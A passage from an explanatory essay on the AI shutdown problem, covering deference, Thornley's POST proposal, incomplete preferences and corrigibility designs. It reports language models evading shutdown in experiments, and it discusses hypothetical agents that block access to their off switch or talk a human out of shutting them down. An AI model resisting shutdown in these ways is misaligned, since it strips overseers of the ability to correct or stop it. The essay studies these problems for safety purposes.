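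A designer also cannot rely on making the human better informed. A second example has three equally likely versions of the system and two equally likely types of code.

| Her system | Value of running code A | Value of running code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If she can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant does best to ask every time. She agrees only on version 2.0, and the average is 1. If she can see the whole number, the assistant does best to run code A without asking and ask only about code B, and the average rises to 4/3. Her extra information lets her stop the one disastrous combination and allow everything else, but only if the assistant never asks about code A. If it still asked every time, the average would be 7/6, so she would gain from knowing more even then.

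Other attempts to encourage deference can backfire in the same way. Giving the assistant less information or letting it send more messages can make it ask less often. In one construction, adding a single message changes the assistant from always asking to almost never asking. Some of these reversals occur even if the human ignores what the assistant's question implies. In that case, having more information can lower her payoff, which gives the assistant a reason to keep her less informed.

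These proofs show that such cases exist, but Garber and colleagues leave open how often the cases arise in practice. The proofs also assume that asking carries no penalty and that the game lasts one round. Still, a human can keep the machine deferring if she knows useful facts that it doesn't, though her advantage is likely to shrink as machines get more sensors and process information faster.

### Values that behaviour cannot reveal

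People's behaviour depends on what they want and on how they turn those wants into choices. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that behaviour alone can't separate the two. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible one. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, a machine could watch people forever without becoming certain what they want, which seems to give it a permanent reason to defer.

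Whether deference can be protected from learning depends on what the human can tell the machine. Suppose Alice refuses every expensive hotel. Perhaps an expensive hotel is worth −10 to her and she chooses well, or perhaps it is worth 10 and she always chooses the opposite of what she wants. Both explanations predict the same refusals, so if Rob starts out giving each a probability of one half, seeing more refusals will never change those probabilities.

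Rob expects Alice to refuse in either case, so asking is worth 0. Booking without asking is also worth 0 on average, and so is doing nothing. Δ is therefore 0, even though Rob is very unsure what she wants. If Rob gave the second explanation a probability of 60%, booking would be worth 2 and Δ would be −2. But if Rob gave −10 and 10 equal probability and believed that Alice would answer correctly, asking would be worth 5 and Δ would be 5.

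Lasting doubt supports deference only if the human can resolve it. When she can't, the machine averages over the possibilities, as in Arbital's argument. Some doubts also make no difference to the decision. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* notes that a robot can learn a person's utilities from her preferences only up to a transformation that keeps their order. Rob could be sure that Alice prefers the hotel to staying at home without knowing by how much, and would then have nothing to ask her.

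A designer could favor one of the two explanations by assuming something about people, such as that Alice usually means what she says about hotels. Her answers would then be useful to Rob, but they would also be evidence about her tastes, and after enough of them he could predict the next one. For Rob's doubt to last and still support deference, Alice must be able to settle the present case even though her past answers provide little evidence about it.

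### Preferences that keep changing

Changing tastes meet that condition, because they make old answers go out of date. Suppose again that Rob's belief about U is a normal distribution with a mean of 1, that each observation has a noise variance of 4, and that Alice decides wrongly 5% of the time. Now let U change by a random amount before each observation, with variance d. Each change adds d to the variance of Rob's belief, and each observation removes some. The variance after an observation, v, settles where the two balance:

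v = 4(v + d)/(v + d + 4)

Keeping the mean at 1 to isolate the effect of confidence gives the following long-run figures.

| Variance of each change in U | Standard deviation of Rob's belief | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.09 | 0.045 |
| 0.02 | 0.52 | −0.045 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.05 |

Rob never becomes sure enough to stop asking if the variance of the drift in Alice's tastes is above about 0.18 per step, as it is with the faster drift. With the slower drift, Rob ends up almost as unwilling to ask as if her tastes were fixed.

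The effect of drift depends on how fast tastes change compared with how fast the machine learns. If Rob makes ten observations after each change instead of one, the standard deviation falls to about 0.51 even with the faster drift, and Δ is about −0.046. So if a designer relied on drift, each improvement in the machine's ability to watch people would weaken its reason to ask them.

Rob also has to expect the right amount of change. If the real drift variance is 0.5 but Rob assumes it is 0.02, Rob will estimate the standard deviation of its error as 0.52 when it is really about 1.85. It will then stop asking while its information is out of date, like the agent that kept serving Kate tea after she switched to coffee.

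### A shutdown request as evidence of danger

Even a machine that has learned a great deal might change its mind if someone urgently told it to stop. The philosopher David Thorstad makes this argument in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, in reply to Thornley's theorem that agents will often try to control whether a shutdown button is pressed.

Thornley's agent compares what would happen if it stayed on with what would happen if it were off. Thorstad says this describes the agent's preferences before anyone has asked it to do anything. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. To represent the effect of a request, Thorstad adds an earlier stage in which a human may ask the agent to shut down. The agent updates its beliefs on the request before deciding whether to interfere with the shutdown button.

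A shutdown request makes the agent think someone is more likely to press the button. It also makes catastrophe seem more likely if the agent stays on, especially if people can show how worried they are. Thorstad expects many agents to prefer shutdown after a request, even if catastrophe is still unlikely, because it would be so bad.

Suppose, for illustration, that staying on is worth 1 if all is well and −1,000 if it leads to catastrophe, and that shutdown is worth 0. The agent prefers shutdown once the probability of catastrophe exceeds about one in a thousand. If the agent initially puts that probability at one in a million, a shutdown request will change its choice only if people are at least 1,000 times as likely to make the request when staying on would lead to catastrophe as when it wouldn't. Even if people always spot a coming catastrophe, they must raise false alarms less than once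 in every thousand safe situations. If the agent has learned enough to put the initial probability at one in a billion, the limit is one false alarm in a million safe situations.

People switch machines off for many ordinary reasons, so a plain request is unlikely to meet this standard. An emphatic warning might, if people reserve it for emergencies. High stakes strengthen the argument, but learning weakens it, because a more confident agent needs a more reliable warning.

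The agent must also care about the outcome people are warning it about. Thorstad replies that anyone who expects resistance here must defend the strong assumption that the agent will be badly confused about human preferences, or largely unconcerned with them, even after people have stated them emphatically. He is right that causing a catastrophe after a clear warning is a much greater failure than not doing everything people want. But a machine with a faulty model might explain such warnings away, as Carey's robot does.

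The argument also covers only part of the shutdown problem. Thorstad considers only agents whose actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent. But a user might switch off an assistant only because she wants a newer one, and an agent that complied only when it inferred danger could ignore her.

Thorstad's second argument doesn't depend on uncertainty. Thornley assumes that the agent doesn't object to tampering with the button in itself. Thorstad thinks an agent that cares about respecting people's preferences would object to tampering after a request, even if the results were otherwise the same. This objection could survive any amount of learning, provided designers can give the agent such a concern and make it strong enough to outweigh the task. Thornley argues that it would be difficult to train an agent to be averse to manipulating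 the button.

Experiments on language models provide some evidence for this debate, though not about catastrophes. Thorstad discusses a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling them to allow the shutdown reduced this rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

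A team at Google DeepMind then told three leading models how to shut themselves down, and the resistance disappeared, including when the team said the shutdown was to replace them with a more capable system. That is encouraging, but a planned replacement isn't a sign of danger, so the result isn't evidence that the models took the request as one. They seem to have complied because the instruction was clear.

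### Making the machine represent its own uncertainty

A machine may also stop deferring because it never represented its uncertainty. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon return to the game in which a human tells the robot about her preferences, and the robot then carries out a new option, keeps the existing one or lets her choose.

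If her judgment is noisy, uncertainty about her utilities is again necessary for deference, so a robot that treats a single best guess as correct, as an ordinary neural network does, has no incentive to defer. But uncertainty isn't sufficient. Suppose the robot's best estimate is that the new option is worth 1 more than the existing one, and her noise on each option has a variance of 1. By their formula, Δ is about 0.26 if the standard deviation of the robot's belief is 2, so the robot defers. If the standard deviation is 0.5, Δ is about −0.20, and the robot doesn't defer even though it is still uncertain.

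They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy preferences. A robot that kept only its single best guess never deferred. Three robots that estimated their uncertainty in different ways all deferred in some cases. The differences between these three were fairly small, and even a rough estimate of uncertainty was much better than none.

Certainty reduces deference even more when the robot is penalised for communicating. A robot with no uncertainty will then never defer, even to a perfectly rational human, because it would incur a penalty for an answer it already knows. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that someone who wants to stay in charge shouldn't penalise the robot for sending messages.

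The way developers collect preferences can also make people seem less reliable than they are. Someone who cares about two things may be unable to say which of two options is better overall. If developers force her to choose, she may choose differently on different days, and the robot will treat her inconsistency as error. Benavoli and colleagues show that a robot without uncertainty will then never defer to her, even though she is rational. Letting her say that she can't compare the options removes this problem.

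Explicit modelling protects deference from premature certainty, which is useful in practice, but it doesn't stop the robot's uncertainty from shrinking as evidence accumulates.

### Putting the shutdown order first

The remaining option is to make obedience independent of what the machine believes people want. Benavoli and colleagues treat the shutdown order as an emergency stop. They prove that a robot will reliably avoid blocking or causing its own shutdown against the human's wishes only if the value it gives to shutdown depends on whether the human has ordered it.

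One way to protect deference from learning is to give the robot a bonus, γ, for following orders, whether that means shutting down when the human has ordered it or staying on when she hasn't. Soares and colleagues' bonus rewards only shutdown. For the robot to obey, γ has to be larger than anything the robot could gain from its task. If each task can be worth up to 10, then γ must exceed 10 for one task and 1,000 for a hundred, so no fixed number is safe for every workload. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because infinity plus 5 equals infinity plus 10, so the robot would have no incentive to do its task well.

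Benavoli and colleagues therefore use lexical priority, in which the robot first compares options by whether they follow the order and considers the task only to break ties. No amount of success at the task can make up for disobeying. They call this "non-Archimedean" in their title because in ordinary arithmetic, enough small gains eventually exceed any large one.

A robot with this ranking can be certain of everything it believes about people and still shut down when told to. Current language models don't reliably rank orders this way. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, is supposed to take precedence over the user's message. But Benavoli and colleagues point out that in Schlatter's experiment, most models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than in the user's message.

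The ranking would also be hard to learn from examples. If the training data don't record whether the human had ordered a shutdown, the robot may learn that shutdown is always good or always bad, whichever is more common. Benavoli and colleagues recommend building in the priority and letting the robot learn only about the task.

Strict priority causes problems when outcomes are uncertain. They point out that a robot that put "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive anywhere, because every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think shutdown is easier because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its effects, as when a qualified pilot takes over from an autopilot. But a robot that can't be certain its switch works has the same problem. If checking the wiring once more reduced the chance of failure from one in a million to one in two million, it would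 check, whatever the effect on the task.

The model also doesn't cover what a robot might do before the human gives her order, because the order is already fixed when the robot moves. A robot that could influence her decision earlier would satisfy its first priority whichever order she gave, so it would favor the order that was better for its task. If the task went better with the robot running, the robot would have a reason to talk her out of shutting it down.

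*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) gives an agent five separate goals. In order of priority, they are waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible side effects and doing its task. Nayebi combines them in a weighted sum rather than giving them strict lexical priority. Because he limits how much the task can be worth, he can set the weights far enough apart that the safety goals outweigh it.

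For example, suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10 and any side effect incurs the full penalty of 1. Weights of 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1 then satisfy his conditions. Acting without approval lowers the first goal's score from 1 to −1, which reduces the weighted total by 86. The agent could gain at most 44 + 21 + 20 = 85 from truthfulness, side effects and task value, so it waits.

Nayebi points out that the agent waits regardless of what it or the human knows, so the reversals that Garber and colleagues found don't arise. But it waits even when asking is pointless. Alice would sometimes lose a hotel she wants by mistakenly refusing it. Bob, whose machine is wrong about him, would usually avoid a hotel he doesn't want.

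Obedience also makes the outcome depend more on the human's judgment. Nayebi proves that an agent can meet the requirements for corrigibility and still do more harm than good. His guarantee that people won't be worse off on average assumes that shutting down is itself harmless and that the human always switches the agent off when, given what she knows, that is the better choice. This design therefore needs a reliable human for deference to be worthwhile, while the off-switch theorem needed one to get the machine to defer.

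The weights become awkwardly large when side effects can be small. If the smallest penalty is 0.001 instead of 1, the weight on avoiding side effects has to exceed 20,000 instead of 20. Nayebi suggests either rounding small penalties up, which makes the agent treat trivial effects as serious, or ignoring penalties below a threshold.

Over many steps the conditions are stricter still, because the agent might accept a small violation now to gain later rewards. Nayebi extends his guarantee to this case by requiring each safety margin to exceed a bound on everything the agent could gain later. The margin for side effects can't be larger than the weight on avoiding them, which is the smallest of the four safety weights, while the bound grows with the sum of all four. The requirement can therefore be met only if the agent values a reward one step away at less than a ninth of an immediate one. Such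 a short-sighted agent would be of little use for long projects, where people would most want to be sure they could still switch it off.

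## Which gaps in preference can evidence close?

The robots described so far all have a preference about whether to defer, and evidence can reverse it unless a designer ranks obedience above everything the robot might learn. An agent could instead have no preference between two options, and whether evidence can give it one depends on why it has none. If a woman can't choose between two flats because she hasn't seen the second, a visit may give her a preference. Another visit won't help if she knows both flats well but can't weigh a short commute against a garden.

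Economists attribute the first woman's gap in preference to incomplete beliefs and the second woman's to incomplete tastes. A machine that is unsure when people want it to shut down resembles the first woman. A machine with no preference about when it shuts down could resemble either, but its gap would persist as it learned only if it resembled the second.

### How a gap differs from indifference

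An agent has complete preferences if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Lederman (2023) describes completeness as an assumption of orthodox decision theory, and Savage's theorem depends on it. The economist Robert Aumann dropped it in 1962 because he found it hard to accept even as a standard of rationality.

Karni and Vierø (2020), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, give the example of a patient with two possible treatments. One is expected to add 20 years of life at 70% quality, the other 15 years at 90%. Suppose she has no preference between them, and her doctor then finds that the first treatment would give her an extra week. If she had been indifferent, the extra week would make her prefer the first treatment. By the small-improvement test, she has a preference gap if she still has no preference and would also have none if the extra week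 came with the second treatment instead.

The test follows from Karni and Vierø's definitions, which start from strict preference alone. A person is indifferent between two options if they prefer exactly the same options to each of them. They prefer the first treatment plus a week to the first treatment, so if they were indifferent between the two treatments, they would also prefer the first plus a week to the second.

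The test is harder to apply to behaviour. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, points out that someone who has chosen x over y either will or won't accept a small bribe to switch. If preference is simply choice, it can have no gaps. Bewley rejects that definition and holds that preferences explain some of a person's choices, while the rest may be erratic without being irrational.

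People often seem to lack a settled ranking. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) describes an experiment about a polluted beach. One programme would clean it completely for $750,000 a year, and another would clean it partially for $250,000. Experimenters asked one group to choose, and 48% chose the complete clean-up. They asked a second group what cost would make the two programmes equally good, and the answers implied that only 12% preferred the complete one. Both groups had the same facts, so it isn't obvious what further information about the beach would have given them a stable preference.

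### Two rules of unanimity

Without completeness, an agent may need more than one probability distribution or more than one utility function to represent its preferences.

Bewley's version keeps a single utility function and uses a set of probability distributions. The agent prefers one option to another only if the first has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. Bewley proves that preferences satisfying his axioms, which are close to the standard axioms without completeness, can be represented this way. These preferences are complete only if the set contains a single distribution. He calls the theory Knightian after the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risks with known probabilities from uncertainty about the probabilities.

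Suppose an act has value 1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails, while doing nothing has value 0. The agent's probabilities of success range from 0.3 to 0.8, so the act's expected value ranges from −0.4 to 0.6. Acting is better than doing nothing under only some of these probabilities, so the agent has no preference between the two. Adding 0.1 to the value of both outcomes of the act moves the range to between −0.3 and 0.7, which still leaves the agent without a preference. An improvement to the act would have to exceed 0.4 to close this gap.

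In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001) study lotteries whose probabilities the agent knows, and represent the agent's preferences with a set of utility functions. The agent prefers one lottery to another only if its expected utility is higher under every function in the set. They prove that preferences that satisfy every standard axiom except completeness can be represented this way, as long as the set of prizes meets a technical condition, and that the set of functions is essentially unique.

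For example, suppose one function assigns 1 to early shutdown and 0 to late shutdown, and a second function reverses those values. An agent that prefers an option only when both functions rank it higher has no preference between early and late shutdown. Adding 0.1 to the value of late shutdown in both functions doesn't change this, because the first still ranks early shutdown higher (1 to 0.1) and the second still ranks late shutdown higher (1.1 to 0).

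Neither rule determines what an agent does when its preferences have a gap. Bewley adds an assumption he calls inertia, under which the agent keeps its existing plan unless it prefers an alternative. He states that inertia is consistent with rationality but does not follow from it.

### Telling beliefs from tastes

An observer who sees only that an agent has no preference can't tell which kind of gap it is. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) calls the two kinds indecisiveness in beliefs and indecisiveness in tastes. It gives axioms for the pure taste model, which has one probability distribution and many utility functions. It also shows that, among preferences that satisfy independence (mixing two options with the same third option leaves their ranking unchanged) and continuity (which rules out sudden jumps), a condition of partial completeness identifies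 those that fit one pure model or the other.

An agent can also have both kinds of gap at once. Galaabaatar and Karni (2013), in *Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences*, give axioms for this general case, with a set Π of probability distributions and a set 𝒰 of utility functions. In the version that Karni and Vierø use, an agent prefers act f to act g if and only if

Σₛ π(s)U(f(s)) > Σₛ π(s)U(g(s)) for every π in Π and every U in 𝒰

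Here s is a possible state of the world, and f(s) is what the act leads to in that state. Bewley's model is the special case in which 𝒰 has one member, and the pure taste model is the special case in which Π has one member. Bewley's case arises when the agent can rank all lotteries with known probabilities. So if an agent cannot rank two options that involve no unknown probabilities, at least some of its indecision comes from its tastes.

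Karni and Vierø turn this into a way of measuring each kind. To measure indecision about an event, they compare a bet on the event with a lottery that has the same two prizes and a known probability r of winning. For any utility function u, the bet's advantage over the lottery is

(π(event) − r) × (u(larger prize) − u(smaller prize))

The second factor is positive for every function that increases with money, so only the probabilities affect the sign. The values of r that leave the agent undecided therefore match its range of probabilities for the event, whatever its tastes. In the example above, these values run from 0.3 to 0.8, a width of 0.5.

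Indecision in tastes can be measured by comparing a lottery of known probability with a certain sum of money. Suppose a fair coin toss pays an agent 100 or nothing, and the agent uses two utility functions, one equal to the amount of money and the other to its square root. The lottery is worth a certain 50 by the first function and a certain 25 by the second. The agent is undecided between the lottery and any certain sum between 25 and 50, and studying the coin can't resolve this because the agent already knows the odds.

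### Why evidence closes one gap and leaves the other

In these models, evidence changes only the agent's probabilities. The agent conditions each π in Π on the evidence and leaves 𝒰 unchanged.

Let x and y be two certain outcomes, the same in every state. The expected utility of x is then Σₛ π(s)U(x), which equals U(x) because the probabilities add up to 1. The rule therefore reduces to

x ≻ y if and only if U(x) > U(y) for every U in 𝒰

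where ≻ means "is preferred to". The probabilities have dropped out, so changing them can't change the ranking. If the agent has a gap between x and y before the evidence arrives, it has the same gap afterwards, however much evidence there is and whatever the evidence is about.

Now suppose 𝒰 contains only one function. The agent can rank any two certain outcomes by comparing two numbers, so it can have a gap only between acts whose results depend on something it doesn't know. If evidence reveals the true state s, every distribution gives s probability 1. The agent then compares U(f(s)) with U(g(s)), so the gap closes.

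Much weaker evidence can be enough. In the example of the act that pays 1 or −1, suppose the agent sees a signal that is three times as likely if the act will succeed as if it will fail. The signal triples the odds of success under every distribution. The lowest probability of success, 0.3, has odds of 3 to 7, which become 9 to 7, or a probability of about 0.56. The highest, 0.8, has odds of 4 to 1, which become 12 to 1, or about 0.92. The expected value of acting now ranges from about 0.13 to 0.85, so the agent prefers to act.

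The distributions are still far apart, with probabilities spanning a range of 0.36, down from 0.5, but even the lowest probability now favours the act. An equally strong signal of failure would have left the gap open, with expected values from −0.75 to about 0.14. A second such signal would have closed it in favour of doing nothing.

The same signal does not change the two opposed functions over shutdown. One still assigns 1 to early shutdown and 0 to late shutdown, and the other still assigns the reverse. A signal about what people want would not change them either.

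This proof is simple because the model already separates tastes from beliefs. Bewley's axioms require the agent to rank lotteries the same way whichever state is true, so the same utility function applies before and after any evidence. A trained machine might not have this structure. Benavoli and colleagues note that machine learning commonly estimates the value of whole acts directly from choices, without separating the probabilities of states from the utilities of outcomes. A designer who trains a system that way has no separate set of tastes to hold fixed, so the theorem alone does not show that learning will leave the system's gaps in preference unchanged.

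### Where the off-switch robot fits

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot has one prior and one aim, so its preferences are complete. It strictly prefers to defer when Δ is positive and is merely indifferent when Δ is zero, so it never has a gap.

A designer might try to make deference last longer by giving Rob, the robot, a set of priors. Suppose the hotel is worth either 10 or −10 to Alice, and Rob's priors for the probability p that it is worth 10 range from 0.3 to 0.8. Alice decides wrongly 5% of the time. Asking her is worth 10p − 0.5 and booking without asking is worth 20p − 10, so asking is better by 9.5 − 10p. For every p in the range, asking is better than both booking and doing nothing. Rob then reads some reviews, all of them favourable. Each was three times as likely to be favourable if Alice would like the hotel as if she would not.

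| Favourable reviews | Range of p | Value of asking minus value of booking | Rob's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 to 0.80 | 1.5 to 6.5 | Ask |
| 1 | 0.56 to 0.92 | 0.3 to 3.9 | Ask |
| 2 | 0.79 to 0.97 | −0.2 to 1.6 | None |
| 3 | 0.92 to 0.99 | −0.4 to 0.3 | None |
| 4 | 0.972 to 0.997 | −0.5 to −0.2 | Book without asking |

With a single prior of 0.8, Rob would stop asking after the second review. With the whole set of priors, Rob has a gap in preference after the second and third reviews. If it follows Bewley's inertia rule, it keeps asking, because asking was already its plan. After the fourth review, booking is better under every distribution, and Rob stops asking. So the set of priors delays the loss of deference by two reviews but doesn't prevent it.

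### Hypotheses or fixed standards

Arbital's agent has a list of candidate utility functions and gives each a probability. A designer could instead keep the same list fixed and let the agent prefer one option to another only when all the functions agree. The two agents would behave very differently despite having the same functions.

Suppose two utility functions, U₁ and U₂, assign the hotel 10 and −10 respectively, and both assign 0 to staying at home. In the first version, they are hypotheses about what Alice wants, so which one is true is an unknown fact about the world, like the weather for the photographer. Rob gives each a probability of one half and expects Alice to answer correctly. In the second version, U₁ and U₂ are both Rob's own standards, so neither is the true one. Rob again expects Alice to say yes half the time.

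| Option | Expected value if the functions are hypotheses | Expected value by U₁ and by U₂ if both are fixed standards |
|---|---|---|
| Book | 0 | 10 and −10 |
| Ask Alice | 5 | 5 and −5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 and 0 |

When U₁ and U₂ are hypotheses, Rob strictly prefers to ask, because Alice says yes exactly when U₁ is true. If they are instead fixed standards, Rob can't learn from her answer which one to follow. U₁ ranks booking first, asking second and staying at home last, and U₂ reverses that order, so Rob has a preference gap between every pair of options and no positive reason to ask.

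An agent that treats the list as hypotheses can therefore find out what Alice likes and serve her better, but after enough answers it will book without asking her. If it treats the list as fixed standards, the gap remains however many answers she gives, because the agent can't use them to settle the question. If Alice said plainly that she hated the hotel, Rob would believe her and still have no preference between booking it and staying at home.

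The difference is starker for the timing of shutdown. Suppose a designer gives an agent the two opposed functions over early and late shutdown, but the agent treats them as equally likely hypotheses about what people want. Each option is then worth 0.5. This is a tie rather than the lack of preference the designer intended, because any small improvement to late shutdown would make the agent prefer it. After one signal that is three times as likely if people want late shutdown as if they want early shutdown, late shutdown is worth 0.75 and early shutdown 0.25, so the agent would give up anything worth less than 0.5 to shut down later.

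Requiring unanimity isn't enough to make a gap permanent, because an agent can also require unanimity among hypotheses. Cailloux and Destercke describe such methods for software that advises people. The software starts with every model that might describe a user's preferences, discards those that conflict with what she says, and treats one option as "necessarily" preferred to another if it is better in every remaining model.

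In their example, each option has a score on three criteria. The software's only information is that the user prefers (0, 0, 2) to (0, 4, 0), and it treats a score two options share as irrelevant to their ranking. It can infer that she prefers (3, 0, 2) to (3, 4, 0), but it can't rank (1, 1, 1) against (0, 2, 2). She may know which of those she prefers, and asking her could close the gap.

Cailloux and Destercke contrast this with rules that leave gaps even when no information is missing. Suppose one option counts as at least as good as another if it matches or beats it on at least two of the three criteria, unless it is worse by 2 or more on any of them. Then (1, 1, 0) beats (0, 0, 2) on two criteria but loses by 2 on the third, while (0, 0, 2) wins on only one, so neither counts as at least as good as the other. The rule and the scores are already known, so no answer from the user would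 change the result.

Economists use sets of utility functions to represent both gaps in preference that evidence can close and gaps that it can't. *Optimal Consumption–Investment Problems under Time-Varying Incomplete Preferences* (2023) distinguishes uncertainty, which is a lack of knowledge about the market, from imprecise tastes, which are rooted in the investor's own preferences. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022), by contrast, suggests that the functions might represent future tastes that the decision maker is unsure about, or the members of a group. Someone unsure of her future tastes may learn what they are, but group members who want different things could share every fact and still disagree. Because the same formula describes both cases, a designer who wants a gap to last has to specify that evidence will never remove a function from the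 set or assign it a probability.

A single agent can combine the two approaches. Galaabaatar and Karni's rule allows both uncertain facts and opposed tastes, so a designer could let an agent learn what Alice wants from a hotel while keeping a fixed disagreement about when to shut down.

### Evidence that opens a gap

Some evidence creates a gap where there was none. Suppose Rob thinks there is exactly a 50% chance that Alice would like a hotel. Booking it would be worth 15 to her if she liked it and −10 if she didn't. The expected value of booking is 2.5, so Rob prefers it to doing nothing. A stranger then tells Rob that Alice would like the hotel. Rob has no idea how reliable the stranger is, so its probabilities that he is right range from 0.1 to 0.9.

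Because Rob started at 50%, its new probability that Alice would like the hotel equals the probability that the stranger is right. This ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, so the expected value of booking ranges from −7.5 to 12.5, and Rob now has a gap in its preferences. Rob would have ended up with the same range if the stranger had said that Alice would dislike the hotel, so it can foresee that it will lose its preference by listening, whatever the stranger says. Statisticians call this effect dilation. Rob could close the gap by learning how reliable the stranger is.

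A set of probabilities can also be so wide that it never narrows. If Rob's probabilities for success include every number strictly between 0 and 1, any signal that leaves some doubt multiplies all the odds by the same amount, which leaves the set unchanged. Such signals could not close a belief gap, but only because Rob could hardly learn anything from them about whether the act would succeed. Bewley's theorem excludes this case because Bewley's set includes its own boundary and every distribution in it gives each possible state a positive probability.

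### Changing choices with fixed tastes

The persistence proof covers preference gaps between guaranteed outcomes. Most real choices are between acts with uncertain results, and evidence can close a gap between such acts even when the agent's tastes never change.

The earlier agent with two fixed, opposed functions over early and late shutdown is moving boxes. It can stack them in a corridor, which adds 0.1 to the value of its task under both functions but would also stop anyone from reaching the off switch. The agent assigns a single probability r to someone coming to switch it off early. If it leaves the corridor clear, it shuts down early with probability r and late otherwise. If it blocks the corridor, it always shuts down late.

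Blocking the corridor is better by 0.1 − r according to the function that favours early shutdown, and by 0.1 + r according to the other function. If r is 0.3, these differences are −0.2 and 0.4, so the agent has a gap in preference. If the agent then learns that everyone has gone home and r falls to 0.05, the differences become 0.05 and 0.15. Both functions now favour blocking the corridor, so the agent prefers to do it.

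The agent still has no preference between early and late shutdown. It blocks the switch because the boxes are convenient there and it thinks nobody is likely to come. To prevent this, a designer must also decide how the agent compares actions that change the chances of shutdown at different times.

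## How would a fixed lack of preference about shutdown timing work?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a rule for actions, such as stacking boxes in the corridor, that only make one shutdown time more likely than another. The agent compares how well each action would turn out for each possible shutdown time, and ignores how likely the action makes each time.

### Why complete preferences leave only a knife edge

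Thornley's proposal grew out of two theorems about agents without such a rule. The first, as *Revisiting the shutdown problem* restates it, concerns an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Suppose the chance of a press is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one. If staying on is worth 10 to the agent and shutdown is worth 3, the expected value is 6.5 for leaving the button alone, 9.3 for trying to prevent a press and 3.7 for trying to cause one, so the agent tries to prevent a press. If shutdown is worth 10 and staying on is worth 3, it tries to cause one.

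The theorem reaches the same result without assuming that the agent maximises expected utility. It needs six weaker assumptions:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of the better of two prospects.
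- It doesn't care about shifts of probability between prospects it is indifferent between.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards.
- It doesn't mind tampering with the button in itself.

Thorstad disputes the last of these for agents that people have asked to shut down. If all six hold, the agent leaves the button alone only when it has no preference about whether someone presses it.

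The second theorem shows how rarely an agent with complete preferences will be in that position. Thornley considers an agent that prefers to earn more money and compares long runs in which it earns $1, $2, $3 or $4 before a late shutdown. If the agent has no preference between a given short run and the $2 long run, complete preferences require it to be exactly indifferent between them, so it would prefer an improved version of either one to the other. It therefore prefers the $3 run to the short run, and the short run to the $1 run. The agent can be indifferent between a given short run and at most one of the long runs. When it compares the short run with any other long run, it prefers either the later shutdown or the earlier one.

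An agent with no preferences among long runs would avoid the problem, but it would be useless because it would be as willing to earn $1 as $4. Soares and colleagues' balanced bonus is meant to keep the agent exactly indifferent between shutting down and staying on, but learning can easily upset that balance. For example, an agent that was indifferent when it expected to earn $2 will prefer to stay on once it learns that it can earn $3.

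### Preferences only between runs of the same length

The second proof depends on completeness, so Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes designing agents with incomplete preferences. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run of the agent, and its length is the number of timesteps before shutdown. An agent satisfies Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) if it has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length and none between trajectories of different lengths.

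A POST agent prefers earning $4 in ten steps to earning $1 in ten steps, but it has no preference between earning $1 in nine steps and earning a million dollars in ten. When people have no preference between two options, a large enough change to either option usually gives them a preference. Thornley has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream. Adding chocolate chips to the mint doesn't change that, but adding raisins would make him prefer the pistachio. No improvement or worsening, however large, would give a POST agent a preference between outcomes of different lengths.

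Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and has no preference if it chooses randomly between the two. He favours this definition over Bewley's inertia rule partly because some choices have no obvious existing plan for the agent to keep to.

Thornley addresses the worry that an agent that chooses at random might toss a coin to decide whether to resist shutdown. In the real world, Thornley argues, the agent will hardly ever face a choice between two definite lengths, because a competent agent is never completely certain when it will shut down. Resisting might leave a 1% chance of early shutdown and complying a 99% chance, but both leave some chance of each length. Thornley calls two gambles like these same-length lotteries, and a POST agent can have preferences between them.

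He argues that a competent agent must have this uncertainty. An agent that gave some length a probability of zero could never raise that probability by conditionalizing on evidence. It would also accept a bet that offered no possible gain and would be ruinous if that length occurred.

### From POST to Neutrality+

POST alone doesn't determine which of two same-length lotteries an agent prefers. Thornley derives an answer by adding conditions, most of which he expects competent agents to satisfy without special training.

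| Condition | What it requires | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| POST | No preference between trajectories of different lengths | Training |
| The same rule for lotteries | Preferences only between lotteries with the same possible lengths | POST plus three conditions called Negative Dominance, Acyclicity and Non-Arbitrariness, or direct training |
| No costly shifts | The agent won't pay to move probability between options it has no preference between | Expected of competent agents |
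| Neutrality | The agent chooses an option that is at least as good at every length and better at one | Follows from the two rows above |
| Maximality | The agent never picks an option if it prefers another available one, and picks randomly among the rest | Expected of competent agents |

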